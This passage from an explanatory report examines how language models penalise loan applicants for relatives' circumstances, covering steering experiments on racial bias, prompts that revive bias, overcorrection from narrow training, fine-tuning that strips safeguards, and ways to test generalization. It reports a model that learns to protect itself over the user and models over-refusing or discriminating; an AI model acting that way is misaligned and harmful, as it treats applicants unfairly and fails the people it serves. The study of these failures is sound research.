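The model's ordinary decisions were equal, so this result does not show that the hidden difference affected them. The natural difference was only about 1% as large as the activations it was part of, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. A push that large might disrupt a model's decisions regardless of its content. However, reversing the push on applications with Black-associated names changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the content mattered as well as the size. Another open model, Qwen2.5,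 showed the opposite pattern, and in a third, Llama-3.1, the pushes produced incoherent output instead of reliable changes.

In practice, something less artificial could bring the bias back. The researchers found instructions that never mentioned race but led the model to approve 37.6% of applicants with white-associated names and 10.0% of the others. They had searched for such instructions deliberately, and the worst ones told the model to consider names. Karvonen and Marks's results are more worrying for an ordinary lender, because a company description and a high bar for selection were enough to produce bias.

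A lender that removes Ruth's penalty should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions, the guidebook or the model. Inspecting activations could give an earlier warning, but it can't replace the test. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features and found none that clearly represented race.

### Overcorrection

A model trained only on pairs like Ruth's could learn to ignore relatives altogether. If 95 of every 100 training pairs call for equal treatment, ignoring relatives gets those 95 right. The other five could include some of the people with the most to lose. If Ruth asked for help choosing a car for a son who uses a wheelchair, the model might recommend a small hatchback he can't travel in. It might overlook that her co-signer is already behind on other loans. It might also have loan papers sent to the address she shares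 with her partner, even after she told it that her partner opens her post and has threatened her over money.

The memory experiments show this risk. When Ning and colleagues added MemAdapter to GPT-5.6-sol with the A-MEM system, average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.0%, but accuracy on tasks that called for personalization fell from 79.7% to 70.7%, a loss that the average alone would not reveal. The effect depends on the model, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B improved on both measures.

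Training can also reverse a penalty instead of just removing it. Tripathy and Buckmann cite two studies in which models trained against bias overcorrected. If a model learned to favour people with troubled relatives, Daniel's default would help Ruth and disadvantage an applicant whose brother had merely moved.

Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that training a model on narrow behaviour often changes its wider character. In its example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A model punished for every mention of a brother's debts might similarly learn to avoid discussing family problems.

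The best protection is to include pairs in which the fact should matter, and to use the same fact in different tasks:

| Fact that changes | Task | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel defaulted, or moved | Ruth's car loan | None |
| Daniel defaulted, or moved | Advice on lending Daniel $500 | A warning about the default |
| The co-signer defaulted, or has a clean record | Ruth's car loan | A lower chance of approval |
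| Ruth's son uses a wheelchair, or doesn't | Choosing a car | A car he can travel in |
| Ruth's son uses a wheelchair, or doesn't | Ruth's car loan | None, unless care costs change her budget |
| Ruth's partner has threatened her, or hasn't | Sending the loan papers | A question about a safe address |

Daniel's default matters in one task and not in another, so the model has to learn how the fact bears on each task. A fixed rule about brothers or defaults would fail on one of them.

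The loss for matched pairs needs only a small change. Training would penalize the squared gap between the actual change in the approval rate and the warranted one:

penalty = λ × (actual change − warranted change)²

The warranted change for Daniel's default is zero. If a co-signer's default should lower approvals by 30 points, a model that ignored it would incur a penalty of λ × 0.09, about six times the penalty for lowering Ruth's approvals by 12 points. A lender could estimate the warranted change for a co-signer's default from past co-signed loans. For the wheelchair and the threats, people would have to judge the answers.

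### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Developers also describe the behaviour they want in general terms. The constitution Anthropic uses in training (Askell et al.) distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should still take into account. If Ruth uses Claude as her assistant, she is a principal and Daniel is a third party. If a bank uses Claude to screen applications, the bank is the principal and Ruth may be a third party to the decision about her own loan.

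Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, though they acknowledge that relying on judgment makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They also consider excessive caution harmful, which is a reason not to have a model refuse to discuss relatives. Judgment suits the varied cases in the table, but a lender also needs to give similar applicants similar answers.

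Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, asks what the constitution lacks by not naming human rights explicitly. A named right against discrimination could help Ruth if a bank marked her down because Daniel was disabled, but it would probably not help if the bank did so because he had defaulted.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a revised public description of how the company's models should behave, now organized around five values. One of them, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value could protect Ruth from an unfair decision and also require the model to notice a threat at home.

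The revised Spec's new part on context explains how memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Daniel's default doesn't reveal Ruth's intentions or preferences, so using it to judge her reliability goes beyond that purpose. But a model has to infer this itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An applicant who shares an address with a brother in default would be a more useful example.

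### Testing whether training generalizes

No developer can write training pairs for every relationship and decision. To find out whether a model has learned the general principle, researchers could train it on facts about brothers, parents and friends in loan applications, then test it on former flatmates and cousins in rental, hiring and insurance decisions. They should vary the relationship and the task separately as well as together, so they can trace a failure to one or the other. Some test files should also reveal the default through bank transfers or saved memories instead of stating it directly.

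Researchers would need to compare the original model with two other versions, one trained only on pairs that call for equal treatment and one also trained on pairs in which the fact about a relative or associate should matter. The table shows possible results as percentage-point changes in the approval rate.

| | Brother's default, car loan (in training) | Former flatmate's default, flat rental (new) | Guarantor's default, flat rental (new) |
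|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted change | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Original model | −12 | −10 | −30 |
| Model that learned only the training cases | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Model that learned to ignore associates | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Model that learned what is relevant | 0 | 0 | −29 |

All three trained models look equally successful in the first column, so a test on familiar cases could not distinguish them. Testing each new combination for a small penalty would require several hundred applicants. The researchers should choose the new relationships and tasks before training begins and hide them from whoever writes the training pairs.

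They should then train the successful model on an unrelated task, such as answering customer emails, and repeat the test. Tripathy and Buckmann cite research in which training for other purposes accidentally removed a model's safeguards. If Ruth's 12-point penalty came back after training on a few thousand emails, a lender could not rely on the original training to protect her.
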